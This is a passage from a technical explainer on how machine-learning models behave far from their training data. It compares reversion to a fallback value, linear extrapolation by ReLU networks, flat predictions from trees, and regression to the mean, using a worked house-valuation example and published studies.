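where C₂ is another constant. The theorem is about what happens if unfamiliar inputs miss the special direction. It does not show that they do, and Kang and colleagues offer that part as a hypothesis, on the grounds that nothing in training aligns unfamiliar inputs with it. The heading they gave the theorem is suitably modest: feature norms "can drop easily" on OOD inputs.

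Another weakness of the proof is that it assumes training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, while the earlier results it builds on guarantee only a solution that small changes cannot obviously improve.

The bound is also looser than it looks. As L grows, the term after ε tends to 1, so the bound tends to C₀(ε + 1). But each of the L layers lengthens a signal by a factor of at most C₀^(1/L), so an input of length 1 can never produce an output longer than C₀. For a very deep network, the printed bound therefore limits the signal from unfamiliar inputs no more than the limit that already applies to every input.

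One step in the proof contains a tighter term that tends to zero with depth, but only because the proof absorbs a fixed factor of √2 into a constant raised to the power 1/L, which tends to 1. With that factor kept, the calculation guarantees only that, in a very deep network, the leading direction accounts for at least about half of a layer's squared weights, averaged over the layers. The other half may go to a second channel. ReLU discards negative numbers, so the network constructed in the proof uses one channel for positive outputs and another for negative ones. The mathematics supports the claim that weights concentrate on very few directions, but it does not establish that the signal collapses whenever an input misses one of them.

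A single direction per layer would not reproduce the measurements. The first layer would turn every input into a multiple of the same list of numbers, so later layers would scale familiar and unfamiliar signals by the same factor. In the trained networks, unfamiliar signals grew weaker relative to familiar ones layer after layer, which requires several directions in each layer.

**Proposition 4.2** adds one bias term to the output, so that the prediction is f(x) + b. It states that, if training settles into a fixed direction,

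b is proportional to Σ y_k, summed over the margin points

The margin points are the training examples that the network gets right by the smallest amount. With an exponential loss, these examples dominate late in training because the loss on all the others is tiny by comparison.

Suppose 70 of 100 training homes sold within a month. The best constant under the exponential loss is ½ log(70/30), about 0.42, which predicts a quick sale. If the ten hardest homes are seven quick sales and three slow ones, their labels add up to +4 and the bias is positive, so it also predicts a quick sale. But slow sales may be harder to recognise. If the ten are three quick sales and seven slow ones, the sum is −4, and the bias alone would predict a slow sale for a home about which the network has no usable information.

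The bias b therefore matches the fallback value only if the hardest examples have typical labels, and even then the proposition establishes only its sign. Because b keeps growing in this idealised training, the proposition can't be used to determine whether it ends up near 0.42. For trained networks, the evidence that the constants match the fallback value comes from the experiment that set the signal to zero.

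### Related explanations

*Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023), published a year before the ICLR paper, described a similar geometry as a cause of wrong answers. The nullspace of a table of weights is the set of representations that the table turns into zero. For the row (1, 0), the nullspace contains every pair that begins with zero, such as (0, 2). Idnani and colleagues found that images from a new domain can lie in the nullspace of the features a classifier learned from its training domain. They demonstrated this in several networks and on five image collections, including rotated digits and ImageNet renditions.

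They also tried a remedy, keeping only the part of each inner representation that lay along the directions most useful for accuracy on the training data. Performance on the new domains consistently improved. This suggests that the discarded part had been disturbing the output, since removing it would have changed nothing if later layers had ignored it completely. When an input is unfamiliar, useful signal can therefore fade while harmful signal is added, and the harmful signal does not necessarily push the prediction toward the fallback value.

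The familiarity hypothesis, which Kang and colleagues cite, explains the fading in terms of the features a network has learned to detect. An image classifier's inner layers respond to features such as fur, wheels or window frames. A picture of an unknown kind of object contains fewer of these, so fewer of the network's internal units become active and the scores for all classes are low. On this view, the low scores reflect the absence of familiar features, and the network cannot detect that something new is present.

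This leads to predictions that would not follow from a general measure of unfamiliarity. A familiar object should produce a weak signal when it is half hidden, and a strange object should produce a strong one when it is next to a familiar object, because the familiar object supplies all the usual features. The grain mill's nine bathrooms could strengthen the signal in the same way.

The constant answer that *When to Trust a PFN* derives for tabular foundation models has a different cause. The model compares the new case with every row in its table and gives each row a score. Its attention layer turns the scores into weights proportional to exp(score), then uses those weights to average the rows' internal features. With three rows and scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first row gets 98.7 percent of the weight, so the result depends on which row the new case resembles. With scores of 0.1, 0 and 0,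 the weights are 36, 32 and 32 percent, so the result is close to a plain average of the table. Cases that resemble no particular row therefore all get nearly the same average.

Nothing has to shrink toward zero here, and bias terms have no special role. The average is over internal features, not prices, so it won't necessarily lead to the mean price.

This explanation requires the scores to level off for unfamiliar cases, which isn't guaranteed. The scores come from multiplying the new case's encoding by the rows, so an encoding fifty times as long would turn 0.1, 0 and 0 back into 5, 0 and 0. According to the paper, the features of moderately unfamiliar cases also stay close to familiar features, but its theorem about detecting harmful shifts requires the two sets of features to be nearly at right angles. The researchers estimated this on ten benchmarks, and none met the condition.

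### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work on image classifiers mostly finds that unfamiliar images produce small signals. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose last representation had only two values, so that the researchers could plot each image as a point. The classifier had never seen photographs of street numbers, and these tended to land near the origin, where both values are zero, rather than in other areas that familiar images rarely occupy, such as the boundaries between classes.

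Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the same tendency for a late stage of training called neural collapse, in which all the images of a class end up with nearly the same representation. They show that, with weight decay, training gradually moves the representations of unseen classes to the origin. The last layer in their derivation has no bias term, so a representation at the origin gives every class the same score and the same probability. This explains why the classifier becomes uncertain, but not why its answer would match unequal class frequencies.

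*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) also supports the idea that the last layer discards much of what makes an input unfamiliar. It splits a classifier's final representation into the part that affects the output most and the part that affects it least. The part that affects it least was better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Similarly, in the two-number example, the unfamiliar home stands out because of its 1.99, the number that doesn't affect the price.

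Even among image models, unfamiliar inputs do not always produce small signals. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined the lengths of final representations in several such models, including vision transformers, and reports that the lengths violate basic assumptions of methods that use them to detect unfamiliar images. It suggests that those methods may need specially trained networks.

The most direct counterexample comes from regression. *TAPIOCA* (2026) gave a transformer problems whose coefficients lay in an unfamiliar range, from 1 to 2, and measured distances between its inner representations. These distances were larger than for familiar problems, and the difference grew through the intermediate layers, the opposite of what happened in the digit and photograph networks. Larger input values alone do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers swapped the training and test ranges,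 the unfamiliar problems had the smaller values but still produced longer representations than the familiar ones.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) casts doubt on a different step. In the toy layer, a signal at right angles to the weights has no effect on the price, but a similar signal had a considerable effect in the transformers this paper studied. These transformers had to work out from a sequence which task they faced. They represented unfamiliar tasks almost at right angles to the directions used for familiar tasks, an arrangement that developed during training. When the researchers removed the direction that the network had learned for unfamiliar tasks, its loss on those tasks rose by up to 0.28, while removing random directions at right angles to the familiar ones made almost no difference. The later layers had learned to use a direction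 that familiar tasks hardly used.

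## How other models answer far from their data

The fading signal described in the previous section occurs inside certain neural networks. Many predictors that work from tables of recorded facts are other kinds of model, and each kind has its own way of turning past sales into an answer for an unfamiliar home.

Suppose a firm has 21 sales, one home at every 100 square feet from 1,000 to 3,000, and each home sold for exactly

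price in thousands of dollars = 50 + 0.15 × floor area

The prices range from 200 to 500, and their mean is 350, which is the fallback value under squared error. A lender then enters data for a house of 8,000 square feet.

| Model | Value of the 8,000-square-foot house ($ thousands) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear model | 1,250 |
| ReLU network that has fitted the line exactly | 1,250 |
| Boosted trees, after many rounds of training | about 500 |
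| Decision tree with two homes in its last group | 492.5 |
| Average of the five nearest neighbours | 470 |
| Gaussian process with a prior mean of 350 and a short length scale | about 350 |

For homes between 1,000 and 3,000 square feet, these models would differ by about $30,000 at most. For this house they differ by $900,000.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds the results to an intercept. Training finds the intercept and slope with the smallest average squared error, here 50 and 0.15, so the prediction is 50 + 0.15 × 8,000 = 1,250. The formula uses the same slope above 3,000 square feet as below it. Whether 1,250 is right depends on whether the relation continues beyond that size, which can't be determined from the sales in the file.

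A small error in the slope also causes larger prediction errors farther from the average home. Real prices are noisy, so the fitted slope might be 0.16 instead of 0.15. A least-squares line always passes through the average home, here 2,000 square feet at 350, so the steeper line predicts 510 instead of 500 at 3,000 square feet, but 1,310 instead of 1,250 at 8,000.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

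A decision tree sorts homes into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests. Training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most. The first test here could be whether the area exceeds 1,950 square feet, which separates ten homes with an average price of 267.5 from eleven with an average of 425. Training then divides each group the same way, down to a minimum size that the developer sets. The prediction for a home is the average price in its group, so each group has its own fallback value.

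The 8,000-square-foot house exceeds every threshold and ends up in the last group. If that group contains the homes of 2,900 and 3,000 square feet, which sold for 485 and 500, the prediction is the average, 492.5. A house of 80,000 square feet would get the same prediction. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, points out that a tree likewise puts any year after its training data ends in the group that contains its last training years.

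A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the sales, so its prediction also stays constant beyond the training data. Gradient boosting adds trees together. With squared error, it starts from the average, 350, and fits a small tree to the remaining errors. If that tree splits at 1,950 square feet, the larger homes have an average error of +75. The model adds a fraction of this, say a tenth, so their prediction becomes 357.5. Later trees reduce the remaining error, moving the prediction for the largest homes toward 500. Every threshold lies between two floor areas in the training data, so the 8,000-square-foot house is on the same side of each one as the 3,000-square-foot house and gets the same price.

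However, a flat prediction does not prove that a case lies outside the training range. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) reports that flexible tree-based models gave a flat response in a policy simulation. It concludes that extrapolation probably contributed but was too small to be the only cause.

Nearest-neighbour methods average the outcomes of the most similar past cases. The five homes closest in size to the 8,000-square-foot house are those from 2,600 to 3,000 square feet, and their average price, 470, is the prediction. Averaging more neighbours lowers the prediction, and averaging all 21 gives 350.

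*TabularMath* shows how much this reduces accuracy when the true outcomes lie above the training range. Three kinds of boosted trees and a random forest had median R² values between −3.35 and −5.22, and a five-nearest-neighbours model had −4.03. All of them did worse than always returning the largest training value (−1.67), because they average that value with smaller ones. A linear model scored −0.76, since most of the underlying formulas are not linear, and a model that also used squares and products of the inputs scored 0.94. In 82 percent of the test cases, every main input was within its training range and only the outcome was unusually high.

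The paper states that none of its tree models can exceed the largest training outcome. This is true of a random forest, which averages training outcomes, but boosted trees add up contributions and can exceed that maximum. Suppose small homes sell for 200 without a pool and 300 with one, large homes without a pool sell for 400, and the training data has no large home with a pool. Boosted trees that each make a single split will eventually learn to add 200 for size and 100 for a pool. They then predict 500 for a large home with a pool, more than any home in the training data sold for.

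### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean m, the price it gives in the absence of any sales, and adds a correction for each past sale:

prediction = m + Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the difference in floor area between the new home and past home i, and training sets the numbers aᵢ so that the predictions match the past sales. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly a sale's influence fades as d grows. With a length scale of 500 square feet, the closest past home is ten length scales away, so its correction is multiplied by exp(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²², and the prediction is almost exactly the prior mean. With a length scale of 5,000, the factor would be exp(−0.5), about 0.61, and the past sales would still have a large effect.

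Far from the data, a Gaussian process's mean approaches the prior mean and its variance approaches the prior variance (*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, 2026). This happens when k fades with distance, as the formula above does. Some users instead choose a k that makes the Gaussian process continue a straight line.

This is the closest counterpart to the reversion that Kang and colleagues observed in image networks, but here the reversion is part of the design, and the user chooses the value. A poor choice can lead to bad predictions. The paper *TabPFN* (2025) compared a tabular foundation model of that name with Gaussian processes whose prior mean was zero. Outside the training range, the Gaussian processes' predictions quickly fell to zero. With that setting and a short length scale, a Gaussian process would predict a price near zero for the 8,000-square-foot house.

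The wider spread was not reliable protection either. The researchers trained both models on 31 points between −1 and 1, then made predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the training range, the Gaussian process's 95 percent intervals contained 72 percent of the outcomes when the true relation was a straight line and 8 percent when it was quadratic. The prior variance limits the spread, and the software had estimated that variance from the training range alone.

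### Neural networks with few inputs

A ReLU unit with one input gives zero on one side of a threshold and a straight slope on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds their outputs, so its own output is a series of straight segments that meet at the thresholds. Beyond the outermost threshold on either side, the output continues in a straight line. The network price = 200 + 0.15 × max(0, area − 1,000) fits all 21 homes and gives 1,250 for the 8,000-square-foot house.

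Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear along directions from the origin almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, the slope at a distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

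A straight continuation is correct only if the true relation is straight and the network has the right slope at the edge of the training data. If noise in the data put a corner at 2,800 square feet and lowered the last slope to 0.10, the network would predict 470 + 0.10 × 5,200 = 990 for the 8,000-square-foot house.

Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear relation if it has enough data and the training examples cover every direction from the origin. With one variable, that means values on both sides of zero. Floor areas are all positive, but if the developer subtracts the average of 2,000, they run from −1,000 to 1,000 and meet the condition. With many variables, the condition is much stricter. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some variables had only positive or only negative values, or when one variable never changed.

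Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to rise toward 100 percent far from the data, and the same straight lines explain why. Suppose a classifier's raw score for "sells for over $400,000" exceeds its score for "does not" by (area − 2,300) / 200. At 2,500 square feet the difference is 1, which the softmax formula converts to 73 percent. At 3,000 it is 3.5, which gives 97 percent. At 8,000 it is 28.5, and the probability of "does not" is less than one in a trillion. The training data contains no houses of that size, so this confidence comes entirely from extending a line.

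In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues published measurements of networks built with three kinds of unit. They trained networks with one layer of 64 units to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. All three kinds fitted x² almost exactly within the training range.

The ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge of its training data. x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point the network's predictions follow about 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives about 27, where the true value is 36.

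The sigmoid network's units level off in both directions, and its predictions settled at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both are above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the training range, and 3, its average over that range. A prediction can therefore level off without returning to the fallback value.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. The trained GELU network diverged on both sides, returning about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and approaches zero in the other, but the network had units growing in each direction. Of its 64 units, 34 grew toward the right and 30 toward the left.

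Of 15 such networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. In the other, every unit grew toward the right and switched off toward the left, so the output on the left settled at the network's final bias term. Even a small regression network can therefore give a constant output far from its data.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones, so it can price a new home from a user's past sales without further training.

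TabPFN v2 (2025) extrapolated poorly. *From Tables to Time* (2025) gave it the first 800 points of a series and had it forecast the next 200. It did not continue linear or exponential trends, and its forecasts stayed within or near the range of the values it had been given. The paper traces this to the model's training, which split each synthetic table at random into examples and test questions. The answers therefore usually lay within the range of the examples, so training rarely required the model to predict beyond it.

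The comparison with Gaussian processes showed the same pattern. Outside the training range, TabPFN's predictions stayed roughly at the last observed outcome, which would be about 500 for the 8,000-square-foot house. If the data follow a rising line, the prediction is a low constant below the range and a high constant above it. *When to Trust a PFN* instead derives a single constant for very distant queries, but the test may not have gone far enough to reach it. On the scale of the 21 homes, a distance of 4.5 corresponds to only 6,500 square feet. TabPFN's uncertainty was more useful than the Gaussian process's. Its 95 percent intervals contained 98 percent of the outcomes outside the range when the true relation was a straight line, and 68 percent when it was quadratic.

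TabPFN v2.5 did much better than v2 in *TabularMath*'s tests of high outcomes, with a median R² of 0.76 compared with −1.34. The developer, Prior Labs, then made extrapolation an explicit aim. Its paper *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the company added synthetic training tasks whose test questions come from a different distribution than their examples. The paper gives a simple example of the resulting extrapolation and notes that most tree-based methods and most other tabular foundation models cannot do this.

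Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the September 2026 version, which encodes each input in two ways. One is its rank among the training values, which is the same for houses of 4,000 and 8,000 square feet because both are larger than every home in the training data. The other is its standardised value, which still differs between the two houses. For regression, the model returns probabilities over a fixed set of bins, so how far it can follow a rising trend also depends on where the outermost bins lie. A developer can't safely assume that these recent models will either give a flat answer or continue the trend in a straight line, and would have to test them on cases held back from the edge of the data.

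In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on people from other regions or income groups, and on data with a different mix of outcomes. The models' scores for ranking cases correctly, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. The models lost accuracy under these moderate shifts, but they could lose the same amount whether their predictions moved toward an average or away from it.

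### When predictions diverge and when they revert

The three conditions to which Rocha and colleagues attribute reversion (bounded outputs, normalisation and many inputs) do not guarantee it.

A bounded output rules out a price of $40 million, but it doesn't make a model revert. The classifier in the example above has bounded outputs, yet it assigns one class a probability of almost 100 percent, which is about as far from the class frequencies as it can get.

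Normalisation can also limit an extreme signal without returning the prediction to the fallback value. In the toy layer of the previous section, a familiar large home had the representation (2, 0) and a predicted price of 550, and a mansion had (4, 0) and a predicted price of 750. A normalisation step that rescales every representation to a length of 2 would turn the mansion's into (2, 0). Its predicted price would then be 550, the same as the familiar large home's and well above the fallback value of 350.

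The number of inputs matters because it affects whether the unusual part of a case lies in a direction the model relies on. Distorting a photograph changes thousands of pixel values at once, and most of the change may lie in directions that the network's weights ignore. If a model has only one input, any unusual value is an unusual amount of the thing the model relies on. With a table of 80 variables, either can happen. A house with 8,000 square feet may be ordinary in the other 79 variables, but its size still lies along a direction that strongly affects the predicted price.

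The most useful question about a case is therefore whether it removes the usable signal or makes it extreme. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a forum comment that its author labels speculation, draws this distinction. It suggests that a model returns to its baseline behaviour when the information has disappeared, and may keep behaving as it did at the edge of its data when the inputs are extreme. The first suggestion fits the blurred photographs in Kang and colleagues' face-age experiment. The second describes trees and TabPFN v2, but not ReLU and GELU networks with few inputs, whose predictions keep moving beyond their value at the edge.

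Rocha and colleagues see divergence and reversion as two forms of the same failure, since neither a network that extends its last slope nor one that returns a default computes the true relation. The 8,000-square-foot house shows why they consider the default more dangerous in some respects. If the house is worth $1.25 million, a valuation of $350,000 is $900,000 too low but typical of the town. A valuation of minus $2 million would be a larger error, but a lender would probably reject it at once. This argument assumes that somebody looks at the number. In an automatic process with no limits on the output, the absurd figure could do more damage.

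The tree's answer of $492,500 may be even harder to question than the average. It is close to the highest price in the file, so it appears to reflect the size of the house.

### What to expect from tree-based models

Gradient-boosted trees were the default for tabular data for decades, according to Prior Labs, although tabular foundation models now lead the standard benchmarks. For a house larger than any in its training data, a tree-based model will usually predict a price near that of the largest comparable homes it was trained on, rather than the average across all the training data.

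How far the edge value lies from the average depends on how finely the model divides the data. For the 8,000-square-foot house, a tree with no splits predicts the average, 350, while a tree with a single split at 1,950 square feet predicts 425. Boosted trees move away from 350 a little with each round, so after only a few rounds their predictions are close to the average for every home, whether or not it resembles the training data.

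When a tree uses several variables, each branch has its own edge. If the tree first separates two neighbourhoods and then splits by size, the house gets the average price of the largest homes in its own neighbourhood, which might be 400 in one and 700 in the other. A category that never occurred in training has no edge. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* treats a disk model absent from training as a missing value. A valuation model that did the same with a new neighbourhood would price the home using its rule for missing entries.

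If no home in the training data has more than five bathrooms, a tree puts the grain mill, which has nine, in the same group as the five-bathroom homes. It does the same with every other measurement that exceeds the training range. The mill's predicted price would then be close to that of the largest, best-equipped homes in its branch. Boosted trees could add up the separate premiums for these features and predict a price higher than any in the training data.

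## Regression to the mean on familiar inputs

A model can undervalue an expensive home even when its training data contains plenty of homes like it. If the inputs leave out part of what determines prices, the predictions will on average be less extreme than the actual prices. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in 1886. Anyone who only compares predictions with sale prices can easily mistake it for reversion on unfamiliar inputs.

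### The size of the pull

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of the effect for least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error. Among cases whose true outcome is y,

average prediction = mean + R² × (y − mean)

where R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the model explains. Suppose the mean price is 350 (in thousands of dollars) and R² is 0.8. Homes worth 1,000 then get an average prediction of 350 + 0.8 × 650 = 870, and homes worth 200 get 350 − 0.8 × 150 = 230. The expensive homes come out $130,000 too low and the cheap ones $30,000 too high.

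To see where R² comes from, write each outcome as the prediction plus an error, y = ŷ + e. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise stretching or shrinking all the predictions would reduce the squared error further. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ. When an analyst plots predictions against outcomes, the best-fitting line has

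slope = Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

and it passes through the point where both equal the mean. The formula is exact at every price only if the average inputs change in a straight line with the outcome, as Lee and Chen assume. Otherwise R² is still the slope of the best-fitting line, but the average prediction at a particular price can lie above or below it.

Deep networks can show a similar slope. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained convolutional networks to estimate household wealth from satellite images, using about 69,000 surveyed locations in 30 African countries. On held-out locations, R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the average slope was 0.79.

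### Why the predictions can still be right on average

Suppose a sales file records only whether a home is small or large, but prices also depend on condition. Small homes sell for 150 in poor condition and 350 in good condition, and large homes sell for 350 and 550. All four combinations are equally common. The predictions that minimize squared error are 250 for a small home and 450 for a large one, which are the average prices for each size.

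Yet every home that sold for 550 got a prediction of 450, and every home that sold for 150 got 250. Half the homes that sold for 350 are small and half are large, so their predictions average 350. R² is 0.5 here, and the average prediction for homes at each sale price is half as far from the mean as the price itself, as the formula implies.

Selecting the most expensive sales also selects for homes in good condition. The model can't predict higher prices for those homes without doing the same for large homes in poor condition, because their inputs are identical.

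*Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (Dobbels, Baes and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation for a network that estimates a galaxy's far-infrared light from its light at shorter wavelengths. The far-infrared light depends partly on factors missing from the inputs, such as how dust and stars are arranged. In an exceptionally bright galaxy, these factors have usually increased the brightness, so the prediction is too low. Dobbels and colleagues regard this as an expected consequence of missing information and argue against correcting for it.

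An inaccurate input has much the same effect as a missing one. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, shows that with a single input, measurement error multiplies the fitted slope by

1 / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)²)

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the measurement error and σ_range is that of the true values. If true floor areas have a standard deviation of 500 square feet and the recording errors one of 250, the factor is 0.8. A model would then add $120 for each recorded square foot when the true premium is $150. When the outcome depends on that input alone, this factor is the same number as R².

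More training data makes the fitted slope more precise but leaves the factor at 0.8. Ting also ran simulations with 10,000 evenly spread examples and exact outcomes, and the pull remained, so it doesn't require a shortage of extreme examples.

### Extra shrinkage from regularisation and random forests

Regularisation can pull predictions further toward the mean than missing information requires. It discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by penalising large weights. For a model with one input, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty might be λw², added to the average squared error, where w is the weight. The best weight is then the least-squares weight divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.25, every prediction is 80 percent as far from the mean as it would be without the penalty. If R² was 0.8 before, the slope of the average prediction against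 true value falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and homes worth 1,000 get an average prediction of 766 instead of 870.

Unlike the pull from missing information, the pull from the penalty makes predictions wrong on average for the homes that get them. Homes that the penalised model values at 766 are worth 870 on average. A developer may still want some penalty, because weights fitted to a small, noisy dataset are often too large for new homes.

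Random forests shrink predictions without an explicit penalty. Each split in a tree is usually chosen from only a random subset of the variables. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that this randomness has much the same purpose as a penalty on the weights. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) derives the linear equivalent, in which averaging many randomised linear models multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor between 0 and 1. If the variables are uncorrelated and 60 of 100 models include floor area, its average coefficient is 60 percent of the least-squares value. Variables more strongly related to the outcome enter more of the models, so their coefficients shrink less.

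Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020), in *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, found that forests predict values too close to the mean even when the inputs determine the outcome completely, as in one test where the outcome was a fixed weighted sum of eight inputs with no noise. The effect remained when they removed the random selection of variables and training cases. They traced it to the averaging within each tree's final groups, which erases any differences that the splits did not capture. On real measurements of aircraft-wing noise, which ranged from 104 to 140 decibels, the forest's predictions ranged only from 110 to 132.

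Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, trained several models on 100 simulated cases with a linear relation and noise. On new cases, the slope of predictions against outcomes was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression (a flexible method with a penalty), 0.44 for lasso (a penalised linear model), 0.32 for boosted trees and 0.25 for a random forest. The result for boosted trees seems to conflict with the earlier tests, in which boosted trees did not show regression to the mean.

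Much of the conflict comes from comparing two different slopes. Malhotra and Karanicolas plotted outcomes against predictions, and missing information alone does not move that slope away from 1. The slope of predictions against outcomes falls whenever information is missing, whatever the model. Most of their simulated datasets also had tens of thousands of cases, while the boosted model in the 2024 paper was trained on 100. That model had a slope of 0.98 on its own training cases, so a developer has to measure the slope on held-out cases.

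### What the corrections cost

Lee and Chen's 2026 paper proposes outcome-calibrated regression. It minimises squared error under the constraint that predictions, plotted against outcomes, follow a line with a slope of 1 through the mean. For a linear model this amounts to stretching every prediction away from the mean:

corrected prediction = mean + (prediction − mean) / R²

With an R² of 0.8, a prediction of 870 becomes 1,000, so homes worth 1,000 now get the right value on average. But the stretching enlarges the individual errors, and the average squared error is multiplied by 1/R², a 25 percent increase here. In one of the paper's simulations, the original slope was 0.669, and the correction raised the squared error from 0.248 to 0.372. With noisier outcomes, the slope was 0.335, and the error tripled from 0.994 to 3.011.

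After the correction, homes given a particular prediction are also no longer worth that amount on average. Homes originally predicted at 870 are worth 870 on average, but the corrected model values them at 1,000. A lender knows the prediction but not the eventual price, so the uncorrected value is the better guess for a single loan. This supports the advice of Dobbels and colleagues.

Correction matters more when a researcher compares groups using predictions instead of outcomes. If an aid programme raises wealth by 10 points on an index, predictions with a slope of 0.79 will show a gain of about 7.9, provided the remaining prediction errors are unrelated to the programme. Pettersson and colleagues tried a training loss from other researchers that adds a penalty for the fifth of the outcomes with the largest average error. It raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.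 Errors at each price level also matter to a tax assessor, since undervaluing expensive homes shifts taxes onto cheaper ones.

No correction can supply information that the predictions lack. In another of Lee and Chen's 2026 simulations, the predictions contained almost no information about the outcome, and the true coefficient was 0.5. The uncorrected estimates were close to zero. The corrected estimates had averages from 0.26 to 0.66 across the eight settings, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.3, so a single estimate was of little use.

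Undoing a forest's extra shrinkage sacrifices less accuracy, because those predictions were already wrong on average. Malhotra and Karanicolas fitted a curve relating outcomes to predictions on the training data and used it to adjust the test predictions. The squared error fell from 14.2 to 8.4 for wing noise, stayed at 0.004 for Ames house prices on a logarithmic scale, and did not rise in any of their seven datasets.

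### How to tell regression to the mean from reversion

A dispute about weather forecasts shows why the method of grouping matters. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin of the record. They took this as evidence that the models could not extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would underestimate outcomes that an analyst selects for being extreme.

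Suppose a forecaster correctly expects 28, 30 or 32 degrees with equal probability and forecasts the average, 30. On days above 29 degrees, the temperature averages 31, so the forecast is one degree too low on average. On days above 31 degrees, the same forecast is two degrees too low.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also compared three AI models with a physics-based model on two-day wind forecasts for 2020. On the wind records that actually occurred, the physics-based model had the smallest typical error, 1.35 metres per second compared with 1.50 to 1.60 for the AI models. When they instead selected cases where an AI model and the physics-based model had both forecast a record, each AI model had the smaller error, although results were mixed when they measured errors against a different set of weather data.

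*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that grouping cases by forecast avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends averaging outcomes within each group of similar predictions. For home valuations, three comparisons separate the effects.

| Effect | Homes to compare | What the analyst would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression to the mean | familiar held-out homes, grouped by sale price | average predictions are closer to the mean than the prices |
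| Extra shrinkage from training | the same homes, grouped by prediction | average prices are further from the mean than the predictions |
| Reversion | homes grouped by how unfamiliar their inputs are | predictions vary less, respond less to the inputs and approach the fallback value as unfamiliarity rises |

An analyst can measure the response to an input by raising the recorded floor area by 10 percent and seeing how much the prediction changes. A least-squares model responds equally at every size, so it can show strong regression to the mean without any reversion.

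A narrower spread of predictions or a weaker response to the inputs does not establish reversion to the mean. Kang and colleagues caution that the spread also narrows when the unfamiliar homes have similar values. A tree's predictions stop responding to the inputs, but they stay at the edge value instead of moving toward the average.

### Both effects in one prediction

In the example with an R² of 0.8, familiar homes worth $1,000,000 get an average prediction of $870,000. Suppose the network's internal signal is half as strong for equally valuable but unfamiliar homes. Their average prediction is then $350,000 + $520,000 / 2 = $610,000. Of the $390,000 shortfall, $130,000 comes from missing information and $260,000 from reversion.

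The galaxy network of Dobbels and colleagues shows a related combination in real data, using 3,618 galaxies from one survey and 715 from another. Its predictions for the smaller survey's galaxies were typically wrong by a factor of about 2 when they trained it on a mixture of both surveys, and by a factor of about 2.7 when they trained it only on the larger one.

Some of the smaller survey's galaxies gave off less far-infrared light, relative to their starlight, than any in the larger one. At longer wavelengths, the predictions for these galaxies levelled off at a minimum value. Most of the 100 galaxies least like the training data were in this group. When the team swapped the two surveys, the predictions levelled off at a maximum value instead.

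Regression to the mean still applies here because the inputs still lack the same information about dust. The levelling-off adds a further error in the same direction for the faintest galaxies. It occurs near the edge of the training range, so the predictions stop responding to the inputs without fully returning to the fallback value.

A third error affected the galaxies above the floor. Their predictions at the three longest wavelengths were too high by a factor of about 1.7, even though almost all of these galaxies resembled the training data. The team attributes this mainly to differences in how the two surveys processed their images.

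## Property valuation models and unusual homes

An automated valuation model (AVM) may price an expensive, unusual home too low because of reversion, but there are other possible causes. Regression to the mean also leads to low estimates for expensive homes similar to those in the training data. Gaps and limits in property records can also make an unusual home look ordinary in the data the model receives.

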